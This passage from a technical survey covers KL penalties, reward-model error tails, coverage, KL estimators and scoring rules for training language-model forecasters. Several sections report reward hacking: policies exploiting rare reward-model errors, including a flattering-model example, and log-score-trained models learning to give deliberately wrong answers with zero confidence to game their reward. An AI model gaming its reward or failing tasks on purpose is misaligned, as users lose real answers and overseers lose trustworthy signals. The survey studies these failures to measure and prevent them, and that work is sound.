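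How much clipping helps depends on the level of the bound. If the developer clips the reward in the worked example at 10,000, the policy still gains 10 points at a KL of 0.0105. If the clip is at 100, the same strategy gains only about 0.37. Clipping also discards useful information when large values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, whose profits are heavy-tailed. With a clipped reward, the agent has no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one. Clipping is more attractive when the reward is only a rough proxy, as in the Atari games where researchers clip changes in score to between −1 and 1.

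A second objection is that training may never find the bad policies. With a heavy-tailed reward the objective has no maximum, so many sequences of policies drive it to infinity, and in some of them utility rises too. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL are more likely to both grow than KL is to shrink to zero. The bad policies are also hard to find by sampling, because a training run would have to draw about 100 million answers from the reference to get one reward above 10,000. A developer who logs rewards would notice one that high. The problem is harder to detect after training, because the policy in the example behaves like the reference 99.9% of the time.

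The objection is weaker if training holds KL near a fixed target, as some RLHF systems do. True utility can then rise only so far if it is light-tailed, while the proxy reward can rise without limit. The policy can always gain more reward by making its rare answers more extreme than by improving its ordinary ones, so training gives little incentive to use any of the allowed KL on quality. A reward that levels off has a similar effect. Once further gains in reward are negligible, the policy does best by reducing its KL, and its utility returns to that of the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues expect bad outcomes in both cases, though for the fixed target they offer only a plausibility argument.

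The weakest assumption behind the good outcome for light-tailed errors is that the errors are independent of true quality, which is probably false for real reward models. The theorems about bad policies under a KL penalty don't need this assumption. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward into true quality and a spurious part and shows that the trained policy reweights each level of quality by an extra factor, which depends on the distribution of the spurious part at that level. If that distribution is the same at every level, the factor cancels. Otherwise it can favor bad answers.

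For instance, suppose half of the reference's answers are good and get a reward of 1. The other half are bad and get a reward of 0, except for 1% of them, which the reward model mistakenly scores at 10. The reward model ranks a good answer above a bad one in 99% of comparisons, so it looks excellent. But under a KL penalty with β = 1, the best policy gives good answers only 1.2% of the time. No reward exceeds 10, so the failure doesn't need a heavy tail.

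Requiring errors to average zero at every level of utility doesn't help either. Kwa and colleagues consider a standard normal utility, with normal errors of variance 4 when utility is between −1 and 1 and no error otherwise. The average utility of answers scoring above a rising threshold tends to 1, not 0 as they state, because among the answers with errors, those with higher utility need a smaller error to pass. Their point still stands, since average utility should have grown without limit. If the errors instead affect answers with utility between −2 and −1, average utility tends to −1, below the reference's average of 0. The average utility of the best policy under a KL penalty has the same limit as β goes to zero.

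Positive results for KL still depend on restrictions of this kind. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves that learning with a KL penalty can tolerate a wrong reward model, but the proof assumes light-tailed noise and a limit on the reward model's error at every point. The paper leaves heavy-tailed settings to future work.

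## Samples: what finite data can show about a tail

In the theorems so far, both distributions are known. An evaluator usually has to estimate at least one from a finite sample, and a sample of a thousand contains very little information about events much rarer than one in a thousand.

### No events in n trials

An event with probability p has a chance of (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np) when p is small, of never occurring in n independent trials. That chance falls to 5% when np reaches ln 20, or about 3. After n trials without the event, an evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that its probability is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. A thousand test conversations without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 failures a day for a model with ten million daily conversations. To support a claim that the failure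 rate is below one in a million, an evaluator needs about three million trials without a failure, and the trials have to resemble real use.

The rule of three limits the true probability but not its ratio to a forecast. Suppose one forecaster predicts a failure rate of one in a million and another predicts one in a trillion. After 1,000 trials without a failure, their total log penalties differ by only 0.001, so the data can't distinguish them. A true rate of 0.3% is also consistent with the data. At that rate, the total variation between truth and forecast is about 0.003 for both forecasters, but the chi-squared divergence of truth from forecast is about 9 for the first and 9 million for the second.

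Rubenstein, Bousquet and colleagues note that estimating an f-divergence from samples is provably hard under weak assumptions about the distributions. Two distributions can agree wherever the samples fall and differ greatly elsewhere.

### Missing mass

The missing mass of a sample is the total probability of the outcomes that don't appear in it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a coin to show how it affects KL. Suppose heads has a chance of 0.1% and a model is fitted to 1,000 tosses by maximum likelihood, which sets its probability of heads to the observed frequency. There is a 37% chance that the data contain no heads, in which case the model gives heads zero probability and forward KL is infinite. Since this can happen at any sample size, the expected forward KL is always infinite.

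But the fitted model is wrong only about an outcome that occurs once in a thousand tosses. More generally, if the chance of heads is below 3/n, missing it affects at most 3/n of future tosses. If the chance is higher, heads will probably appear in the data, and the fitted probability will usually be within a modest factor of the true one.

A language model gives every answer a nonzero probability, so its KL stays finite. But an answer the model could not have learned still contributes the logarithm of its density ratio, which can grow in proportion to the answer's length. Chen and colleagues construct a family of models with one adjustable parameter. For any method of fitting that parameter, there is a data distribution for which the fitted model's forward KL is at least H/(4n) with probability at least one quarter, where H is the number of tokens per answer and n is the number of training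 examples. For 1,000 examples of 10,000 tokens each, this bound is 2.5 nats.

### The coverage profile

Chen and colleagues propose measuring how often a model badly underrates an answer, without regard to how badly. The coverage profile at N is

Cov_N = probability, for an answer y drawn from the data distribution, that data(y)/model(y) ≥ N

Smaller values are better. Forward KL is the mean of the log density ratio under the data, and the coverage profile is its tail, the share of answers for which the log ratio is at least ln N. In the coin example, the coverage profile is 0.001 for every N, while forward KL is infinite.

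The scale N matters because of best-of-N sampling. If a model gives a good answer 1/N of the probability it should, a user needs roughly N times as many draws to get it. Chen and colleagues prove that, for tasks with a right-or-wrong reward, how much reward best-of-N loses relative to a comparison policy depends on that policy's coverage profile at about the same N.

Whether a coverage profile of 0.001 is good depends on the use. A model that never finds the right answer to one prompt in a thousand loses very little reward. A forecaster who gives zero probability to a disaster that strikes one day in a thousand has the same profile but has made a serious mistake, and the log score is better suited to that case.

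A small KL guarantees good coverage:

Cov_N ≤ KL / ln(N/e)

To see why, let w be the density ratio of data to model. The function ln w + 1/w − 1 is never negative and increases once w is above 1. Its average under the data is at most KL, because 1/w averages at most 1. For answers with w ≥ N, the function is at least ln N − 1 = ln(N/e), so KL is at least Cov_N × ln(N/e).

With a KL of 1 nat, at most 17% of answers can be underrated by a factor of 1,000 or more. The bound quickly becomes useless as answers get longer. In the earlier 1,000-token example, where the KL is 10 nats, N would have to be about 10⁴⁴ to guarantee a coverage profile of at most 10%.

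The main theorem in *The Coverage Principle* avoids this. Let M(ε) be the number of models needed so that every model in the family is within ε of one of them in the log probability of every answer. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to a constant factor, the maximum likelihood model satisfies

Cov_N ≤ (1/ln N) × min over ε of [ln M(ε)/n + ε] + [ln M(c ln N) + ln(1/δ)]/n

where c is a fixed constant. The first term is roughly the usual statistical error, divided by ln N, so it shrinks further into the tail. The second term covers missing mass, and it needs only a coarse count of the models. Neither contains the largest density ratio, and for the simple language models that Chen and colleagues analyze, the length of the answers enters only through a logarithm. In this sense coverage generalizes faster than cross-entropy, the average log penalty that language models minimize in training,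 which differs from forward KL by a constant.

The proof relies on the log score's heavy penalty for underrating examples that occur. If a model underrates a training example by at least a factor of N, its log likelihood on that example is at least ln N lower than the true distribution's. The maximum likelihood model fits the training data at least as well as the true distribution does, so it must make up these losses on other examples, where it can gain only a limited amount by chance. This limits the number of badly underrated examples. The argument requires the true distribution to be in the model family. Otherwise, the coverage profile may depend on the KL divergence between the true distribution and the best available model. The argument also assumes that training finds the maximum. With plain stochastic gradient descent, coverage error can grow with answer length, though normalizing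 the gradients removes that dependence.

Chen and colleagues tested the idea on a graph-reasoning task for which they knew the true distribution of answers. Forward KL improved throughout training, but coverage sometimes got worse. KL and coverage predicted the success of best-of-N about equally well for small N, but coverage was the better predictor for large N, where the checkpoint with the lowest KL was not the best one to sample from. KL at the end of training grew linearly with problem length, while coverage did not depend on it.

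KL and Cov₁₀ can move in opposite directions. Suppose common answers make up 90% of the data and rare ones 10%. An early checkpoint assigns them probabilities of 30% and 5%, and puts the rest on nonsense. A later one assigns them 85% and 0.5%. KL falls from 1.06 to 0.35, but Cov₁₀ rises from zero to 10%, and the chance of at least one rare answer in 50 draws falls from 92% to 22%. The later checkpoint has the better log score, but someone who plans to draw 50 answers and needs a rare one should prefer the earlier checkpoint.

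Nobody knows the true probability of an answer in ordinary text. Cross-entropy can replace forward KL for ranking models, but researchers need another substitute to measure coverage.

### A test on language models

*TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) uses pass@K, the share of problems for which at least one of K sampled answers is correct, as the substitute. Its method changes the fine-tuning on example answers that precedes reinforcement learning. It records the model's loss on every example at the start, then at each step drops the examples in the batch whose losses have fallen the most and trains on the others. Standard fine-tuning would keep raising the probability of answers the model already gives easily, at the expense of other answers.

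On a graph task in which each graph had eight valid paths and one rewarded path, standard fine-tuning had the best cross-entropy and pass@1, but TailSFT and two simpler filters had substantially better pass@8. TailSFT was slightly worse than the simpler filters there because every prompt started with the same room for improvement and the initial losses added only noise.

The larger test used OLMo-3 7B, an open language model, with four sets of training data and eight benchmarks in mathematics and programming, combined into 18 pairs. Pass@16 rose in 15 of the 18 pairs, while pass@1 rose in nine and fell in nine. Malladi and colleagues then continued training some of the checkpoints with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. Starting from TailSFT gave a higher final pass@1 in all five comparisons,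 by 1.2 to 3.9 percentage points. The largest gain was on MBPP+, a set of short programming problems, after fine-tuning on BigCode data:

| MBPP+ score | Standard fine-tuning | TailSFT |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 before reinforcement learning | 53.0% | 51.4% |
| Pass@16 before reinforcement learning | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Pass@1 after reinforcement learning | 69.6% | 73.5% |
| Pass@16 after reinforcement learning | 75.9% | 78.7% |

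Someone choosing between the two checkpoints by pass@1 would have picked the one that turned out worse. The evidence is modest. The 3.1-point gain in pass@16 on 120 competition mathematics problems is fewer than four problems, and pass@16 fell by 2.7 points in one of the programming tests. The biggest improvement, from 24% to 41% on a test of predicting a program's output, came with a rise in pass@1 from 4% to 13%, so preserving rare answers doesn't fully explain it. Malladi and colleagues also offer a way to predict when the method will help. Of the 11 pairs where standard fine-tuning lost more coverage than it gained on problems the base model could sometimes solve, TailSFT improved coverage in ten and left it about the same in one.

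### Three estimates of reverse KL

Averaging the log density ratio over answers drawn from the policy is only one way to estimate reverse KL. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, discusses the estimators that most training code now uses. With w as the policy's probability for a sampled answer divided by the reference's, they are:

| Estimator | Formula | Average over the policy's answers | Average gradient if placed in the loss |
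|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | ln w | reverse KL | zero |
| k2 | ½ (ln w)² | close to reverse KL when w is near 1 | gradient of reverse KL |
| k3 | ln w + 1/w − 1 | reverse KL | gradient of forward KL |

The k1 estimator is unbiased, but it can be negative on a sample even though KL never is. The k2 estimator is never negative, but it is biased. The k3 estimator is also never negative, because it uses the same function as the proof of the coverage bound. It is unbiased as long as the policy can give every answer that the reference can, because 1/w then averages 1 over the policy's answers.

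When the policy is close to the reference, k3 has much lower variance than k1. If every ratio is within 1% of 1, the k1 values range up to 0.01 on either side of a mean near 0.00005, while the k3 values are all between zero and about 0.00005.

k3 can be noisier than k1 when the policy is far from the reference. It includes the term 1/w, whose variance under the policy is the chi-squared divergence of the reference from the policy, and this can be huge or infinite even when KL is small. Suppose the reference refuses a certain request half the time and the policy refuses it once in 10,000 times. The true reverse KL is 0.692. The k3 value is about 4,990 for a refusal and 0.193 for any other answer, so refusals account for 72% of k3's expected value. A sample of 1,000 answers from the policy has a 90% chance of containing no refusals, in which case k3 gives 0.193 and k1 gives 0.693, which is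 close to the true value. The standard deviation of a single k3 value is about 50, compared with 0.09 for k1.

In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) measured this in a GPT-2 model they had fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. They drew 4,000 continuations of each of 512 prompts. With one sample per estimate, k1 gave 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16, and k3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. They traced k3's spread to negative reviews, which the original model wrote often and the fine-tuned model almost never wrote.

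Amini and colleagues attribute the low average of k3 to numerical instability, but missing mass would have the same effect. The two averages differ by 0.48, so 1/w averaged about 0.52 in the samples instead of 1. One would expect this if about half of the original model's probability belonged to reviews that the fine-tuned model never produced in those draws.

They recommend replacing the log ratio of each sampled token with the exact KL between the two models' distributions over the next token, which both models compute anyway. This estimate is unbiased, is never negative and had a standard deviation of 0.11. It can also detect some rare behavior that doesn't occur in the sample. If a policy gives an extreme answer one time in a thousand and the true KL is 0.0105, a sample of only ordinary answers gives an estimate of −0.001 under k1 and 0.0000005 under k3. If a single token decides between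 an ordinary and an extreme answer, the exact KL at that token is 0.0105, even if the sample contains no extreme answers.

### Errors in the gradient

Training uses the gradient of KL to update the policy, and an accurate estimate of KL can have the wrong gradient. KL is an average over the policy's own answers, so changing the policy changes both the log ratio of each answer and how often that answer occurs. When a developer adds an estimate to the loss and differentiates it automatically, the result includes the change in the estimate's value for each answer but omits the change in how often the answer occurs. The last column of the table lists the resulting gradients, which Tang and Munos (2025) derive in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. The k1 estimator's gradient averages zero, so it adds noise without restraining the policy. The k2 estimator has the right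 gradient although its value is biased. The k3 estimator has the gradient of forward KL.

The gradient of k3 is (1 − 1/w) times the gradient of ln π. Averaging this over the policy's answers removes the 1 term, and the factor 1/w turns the average over the policy into an average over the reference. The result is −Σ π_ref ∇ ln π, which is the gradient of KL(π_ref || π).

Training this way has a different optimal policy, which Tang and Munos give as βπ_ref/(λ − r), where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the toy case of the flattering model at β = 1, the best policy flatters 60% of the time under reverse KL and 80% under forward KL. The constant λ must also exceed the highest reward, so if the reward has no upper limit, there is no best policy, even when the reward is light-tailed.

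Instead of putting the estimate in the loss, one can subtract it from the reward as a fixed number, which gives the correct gradient for k1. In the refusal example, the rare refusal has a log ratio of −8.5, so with k1 in the reward it receives a bonus of 8.5β, which makes refusals more common again. With k3 in the reward, the same refusal receives a penalty of 4,990β, which makes refusals even rarer. With k3 in the loss, training raises the refusal's probability, as it should, but puts a weight of about 5,000 on a single answer.

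Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using either k1 or k3 in either the reward or the loss. Training collapsed with k3 in the reward. It was unstable at several penalty weights with k1 in the loss, although that penalty should have no effect on average. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss. Using k1 in the reward, the only combination with an unbiased gradient, gave better results than k3 in the loss on mathematics and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions.

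The large weights on rare tokens also destabilize training in practice. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), which studies language models that generate text by gradual refinement, reports severe gradient spikes with k3 and steady training with k2.

According to *Read on DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek corrected the k3 estimator for its V3.2 model because the gradients become unbounded when the policy's probability is far below the reference's. The correction multiplies k3 by a ratio that equals 1 but has a nonzero gradient, which restores the missing part of k3's gradient. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) objects that even with a better estimator, a tiny absolute change in a rare token's probability can still affect KL more than a much larger change in a common token's.

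Long answers add a complication because each token affects which tokens can follow. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* shows that a separate penalty on each token leaves out that token's effect on the KL of later tokens, and reports better pass@16 in its main large-model test when the penalty includes that effect. But Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, find that penalizing each token separately works better for long chains of reasoning. The experiments of Shah and colleagues don't settle which approach is better for long answers, because their answers had at most 1,024 tokens.

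*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that, as of November 2026, nearly every GRPO implementation still puts k3 in the loss. A training run that its developers describe as using a reverse KL penalty may therefore have enforced something closer to forward KL, which allowed about seven times as much harm as reverse KL in the earlier comparison at a matched budget.

### The Pareto k diagnostic

All these properties assume that the answers come from the policy whose KL the developer wants to estimate. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* states that k3 no longer estimates either direction of KL on tokens from any other source. Developers often have answers from an older policy or from the reference. They can correct for this with importance sampling, which weights each answer by the density ratio of the distribution they want to the one they sampled from. If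 a few weights are much larger than the rest, those few answers largely determine the estimate.

In *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues propose a check on the tail of these weights. They fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for values above a high threshold, to the largest weights in the sample. Its shape parameter k describes how heavy the tail is. When k is positive, the chance of a weight above x falls roughly like x^(−1/k), so powers of the weight below 1/k have a finite average. The variance is therefore finite when k is below 0.5. In practice the estimates remain usable until k reaches about 0.7. Above that, the required sample size grows so quickly that Vehtari and colleagues advise against trusting the result.

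The Rényi divergence of order α is finite for orders below 1/k. The practical limit of k = 0.7 corresponds to an order of 1.43, which is between KL (order 1) and chi-squared (order 2). For the exponentially tilted policy with an exponential reward tail, the density ratios under the reference have a tail like x^(−β), so k equals 1/β. This gives a k of 0.5 at β = 2 and 0.8 at β = 1.25. The second value is above the limit, so we can't reliably use answers from the reference to estimate averages under that policy.

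A high k is a good reason to distrust an estimate, but a low k is weaker evidence that the estimate is sound, because the fit uses only the weights in the sample. If the large weights belong to answers that the sampling distribution produces once in 100 million draws, a sample of 10,000 will almost certainly contain only ordinary weights, and k will be low.

### Extrapolating to rare behavior

An evaluator needs an assumption about the shape of the tail to draw conclusions about events rarer than those in the sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) make such an assumption about how failures vary across prompts. Each prompt has an elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with some unwanted behavior, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. For a specific harmful text, an evaluator can compute this probability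 directly from the model, so a thousand prompts yield a thousand informative probabilities even if none of them produces a failure.

Jones and colleagues take the largest of these probabilities and convert each one, p, into a score, −ln(−ln p). According to extreme value theory, far enough into the tail, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score should fall in a nearly straight line as the score rises. They fit this line and extend it to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

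Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts produces no failures, but the highest elicitation probability among them is one in a million and the hundredth highest is one in a trillion. Prompts as bad as the worst are then 100 times rarer than prompts as bad as the hundredth, and their ln(1/p) is half as large. If ln(1/p) keeps halving with each 100-fold increase in rarity, the worst of a million prompts has an elicitation probability of about 0.8%, and the worst of a billion has one of about 18%, so failures should be expected in larger samples.

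In their experiments, the method predicted behavior across up to three orders of magnitude more prompts than it used. The forecast depends on the assumption that deployment prompts resemble the tested ones. If some users discover a new kind of jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat the model's safeguards, those prompts may lie on a different line, and the original thousand prompts would not reveal it.

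In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) study a narrower problem, estimating how often a small language model's most likely next token is a particular rare one when the inputs come from a precisely defined distribution. They could check the estimates because they found the true probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, by running about four billion inputs. The estimation methods were limited to about 65,000 inputs, so plain sampling would usually find no occurrences.

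They scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability p and an estimate q, it is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

This loss applies the function behind k3 to the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. Because the loss depends only on that ratio, a tenfold underestimate gives a loss of 6.7 whether the true probability is one in 100,000 or one in a billion. The log regret of the same error is 10,000 times smaller in the second case, so an average of log regrets would mostly reflect the least rare outputs. A tenfold overestimate gives a loss of only 1.4, and this asymmetry suits safety work.

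Squared error in the logarithm of the probability also depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the true probability, but it leads to estimates that are too low when the true probability is uncertain. Suppose an estimator can't tell whether an output has probability one in a million or one in 100 million, and both are equally likely. The average probability is about 5 in 10 million. The expected squared log error is lowest at the geometric mean, 1 in 10 million, which understates the expected number of occurrences by a factor of about five. The expected Itakura–Saito loss is lowest at the average.

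Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling with activation extrapolation. Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the target token more likely, then reweights the results to reflect how often those inputs normally occur. Activation extrapolation fits a simple distribution to the network's internal activations on ordinary inputs and calculates how often the target token would score highest. Importance sampling had the lower loss, and both methods beat plain sampling. The models had at most four layers, and the behavior studied was the output of a single token. In a large model, importance sampling would first have to find inputs that trigger the failure, and a fitted distribution can miss a trigger that produces activations unlike those from ordinary inputs.

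## Experiments: training forecasters with different scoring rules

Using any strictly proper score as the training reward would produce the same forecasts if data were unlimited, the model perfectly flexible and optimization perfect. Real training meets none of these conditions. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained one language model with five scoring rules to measure how much the choice matters (*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*).

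### Five rewards for one model

Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about the news and tested it on another 965. The model received a question, such as whether US consumer prices would rise by at least 4% over a year, along with articles published before a cutoff date. It then generated reasoning followed by a probability. For each reward, they ran 200 steps of Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, with the same data and settings and no KL penalty.

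Three of the rules were the log score, the Brier score and the spherical score. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the forecast. The other two were beta scores. A beta score adds up the losses of users with different costs of protection, as in the flood example, with more weight on some costs than others. Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight on low probabilities and Beta(8,8) on probabilities near 50%.

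Turtel and colleagues drew five forecasts per test question and scored all of them. The table shows each score as a penalty, so lower is better in every column.

| Trained with | Log | Brier | Beta(2,8) | Beta(8,8) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.5132 | 0.1653 | 0.0993 | 0.1093 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.5185 | 0.1648 | 0.0996 | 0.1078 | 0.057 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.5223 | 0.1677 | 0.1003 | 0.1107 | 0.045 |
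| Spherical | 0.5273 | 0.1680 | 0.1017 | 0.1094 | 0.054 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.5536 | 0.1731 | 0.1093 | 0.1113 | 0.095 |
| No training | 0.5585 | 0.1861 | 0.1067 | 0.1297 | 0.110 |

Switching from the Brier score to the log score changes the order of only the top two models. They don't swap if the evaluation uses a single forecast per question, where the Beta(2,8) model is best under both scores, or the median of five forecasts, where the Brier model is best under both.

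The choice of metric matters more for the Beta(8,8) model. Its Brier score is clearly better than the untrained model's, but its Beta(2,8) score is worse. With a single forecast per question, its log score is also worse, at 0.5606 against 0.5583. So whether this training helped depends on how much the evaluator cares about errors at low probabilities.

Training on a score also didn't reliably produce the best model under that score. The log and Brier models came first under their own rules, but the spherical and Beta(2,8) models came third under theirs, and the Beta(8,8) model came last of the five trained models.

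Turtel and colleagues also used a statistical model to divide each improvement in Brier score into three parts: less systematic error (bias), forecasts that track the outcomes more closely (information) and less random variation (noise). The log and Brier models both improved on the untrained model's score by about 10%. The log model gained 6.1 percentage points from less bias, 1.3 from more information and 2.6 from less noise. The Brier model gained 5.8, 3.7 and 0.4. It was also the best at ranking events that happened above events that didn't. A user who can average several forecasts might prefer the Brier model, since averaging removes noise but can't add information.

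Most of these results come from one training run per reward. For log and Brier, Turtel and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds, and the log-trained models then had the better average on both scores:

| Average of three runs | Log | Brier | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-trained | 0.5126 | 0.1651 | 0.043 |
| Brier-trained | 0.5242 | 0.1662 | 0.066 |

The gap in Brier score is too small to mean much, because the best and the worst of the six runs were both Brier-trained. The gap in log score is more convincing, because all three log-trained runs beat all three Brier-trained runs, which would happen one time in twenty if the reward made no difference. The contrast between less noise and more information also held across the seeds.

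### Same ideal forecast, different lessons

For each question, Dr. GRPO sampled eight forecasts and computed a reward for each by scoring it against the outcome. A forecast's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the eight. Training makes forecasts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so the model learns only from differences in reward among forecasts for the same question.

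These differences depend on the curvature of the scoring rule, which determines how heavily it penalizes an error of a given size at each probability. For an event that happens, the table shows how much the reward increases when the forecast rises by ten percentage points, from 1% to 11% and from 40% to 50%.

| Rule | 11% rather than 1% | 50% rather than 40% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 2.40 | 0.22 | 10.7 |
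| Beta(2,8) | 0.24 | 0.028 | 8.4 |
| Brier | 0.19 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| Spherical | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.7 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.00006 | 0.16 | 0.0004 |

The true probability still scores best on average under all five rules. Suppose seven of the eight forecasts are 11% and one is 1%. If the event happens, the low forecast has an advantage of −2.10 under the log score and −0.16 under Brier. If it doesn't, the advantages are +0.09 and +0.01. Under both rules, the low forecast's average advantage is negative when the true chance is 11% and positive when it is 1%.

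But a network can't correct every forecast independently, because the same parameters produce all of them, and 200 steps leave many errors in place. The curvature influences which errors training removes first. Under Beta(8,8), if the model's forecasts on a question all fall between 1% and 11%, they earn practically the same reward, so the model learns almost nothing from that question. Most of the events in the data didn't happen, so many of the right forecasts were presumably low, which may explain why the Beta(8,8) model did so poorly.

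Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can undo the scoring rule's propriety. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *AlphaBet* that subtracting the group's average reward leaves the ideal forecast unchanged, but dividing by the standard deviation generally shifts it.

The effect is easy to see for a yes-or-no question when the forecasts in a group are close together. Differences in reward are then roughly proportional to differences in forecast, and the choice of scoring rule affects only the constant of proportionality, which the division cancels. Forecasts are therefore rewarded for being higher than the group if the event happens, and rewarded equally for being lower if it doesn't. When the true chance is 30%, the lower forecasts are rewarded 70% of the time, so training pushes the forecast toward zero whether the developer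 chose the log score or Brier.

Ye and colleagues tested this on GLM-4.5-Air, an open model that searched for news and then forecast the answers to prediction-market questions. With either a Brier or a log reward, dividing by the standard deviation made the forecasts too extreme. Both the Brier and log scores got worse, while the share of questions where the model's top answer was right hardly changed. With more than two outcomes, the division can also make forecasts too flat. Turtel and colleagues left out the division for this reason, so their comparison tests the scoring rules themselves.

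### Clipping and the missing tail

Turtel and colleagues clipped every forecast to between 0.001 and 0.999 before scoring it. The worst possible log penalty is then 6.9 instead of infinity, and a forecast of one in a million gets the same score as one in a thousand. Clipping therefore removes the log score's severity toward tiny probabilities, which Selten objected to and the score's defenders value.

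Clipping the log score helps developers set a penalty for the answers models sometimes give from which no probability can be read. Developers want this penalty to be at least as large as the one for the worst readable forecast, but an unclipped log score has no largest penalty. Turtel and colleagues set the penalty for an unreadable answer at 8. The Brier score doesn't have this problem because its largest penalty is 1. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), which trained a 14-billion-parameter model with a Brier reward, tried a penalty of 1 for unreadable answers and also a milder one of 0.25, the same as for a forecast of 50%.

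The way forecasts are clipped also affects whether honesty is optimal. If the whole forecast is clipped, as in the experiment of Turtel and colleagues, honest forecasts are still optimal, although other forecasts can tie with them. Some implementations instead put a floor under the probability of whichever outcome occurred, and Ye and colleagues note that the log score is then no longer exactly proper. Suppose the floor is 0.001 and one of several outcomes has a 0.2% chance. A forecaster who gives that outcome zero and spreads the 0.2% over the others gains about 0.0020 on average when something else happens. If the outcome does happen, the extra penalty is ln 2, which lowers the average score by only 0.0014. With this floor, forecasters score better on average by announcing zero for any outcome with a chance below about 0.27%.

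Even without clipping, the test would have contained little evidence about rare events. About 28% of the test events happened, or roughly 275 of 965. If all 7,076 training questions had been about one-in-a-thousand events, only about seven would have happened.

The log score is also sensitive to individual questions on a test of this size. Suppose one model gives an event 0.1% in all five forecasts, another gives it 1%, and the event happens. This one question raises the first model's average penalty by 0.0024 more than the second's. Two such questions would account for most of the 0.0053 gap between the log and Brier models in the main comparison.

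The settings were not tuned separately for each reward, and the models' average answer length ranged from 363 tokens after spherical training to 2,692 after Beta(8,8) training. The experiment is good evidence that the reward affects calibration and noise at ordinary probabilities, but it provides almost no evidence about which reward produces the best forecasts of catastrophes.

### Rewarding stated confidence

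A second group of experiments trains models to answer a question and state how confident they are that the answer is right. Some researchers prefer a bounded score here for a reason that has little to do with Selten's. Unlike a weather forecaster, the model can affect the outcome it is forecasting, because it produces the answer. It can make a perfect forecast by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

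Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtract the Brier score of the stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p honestly, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p²

This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. With the log score in place of Brier, the expected reward is

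p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

which is negative for p between 0 and about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns exactly 0, so the model should give up on any question where its best answer has less than a 65% chance of being right.

Damani and colleagues built a toy task in which this happens. The model was given up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and could either predict the next draw or give an invalid answer. The log-trained model learned to give the invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. Its Brier score and calibration error were perfect, but its accuracy was zero. The Brier-trained model was right 34% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02.

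On a realistic task the difference was much smaller. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, after removing some of the relevant passages:

| Reward | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
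| Correctness and log | 59.5% | 0.22 | 0.07 |

The model trained with the log score didn't give up on questions, although the reward created an incentive to do so. Damani and colleagues suspect that whether a model gives up depends on the data and the model's size.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, did find it in realistic data. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a similar version of HotpotQA and measured accuracy by difficulty:

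| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Plus Brier, weight 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Plus Brier, weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Plus log, weight 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Plus log, weight 0.19 | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

The models gave up most often on the hard questions, as the theory predicts. The Brier score is bounded, but with a weight of 2 it also rewards giving up whenever the chance of being right is below one half, so a bounded score isn't enough to prevent this. A bounded score also isn't necessary in practice. With a weight of 0.19, the log score rewards giving up only when the chance of being right is extremely low, and clipping the confidence at about 0.5% removes that incentive too.

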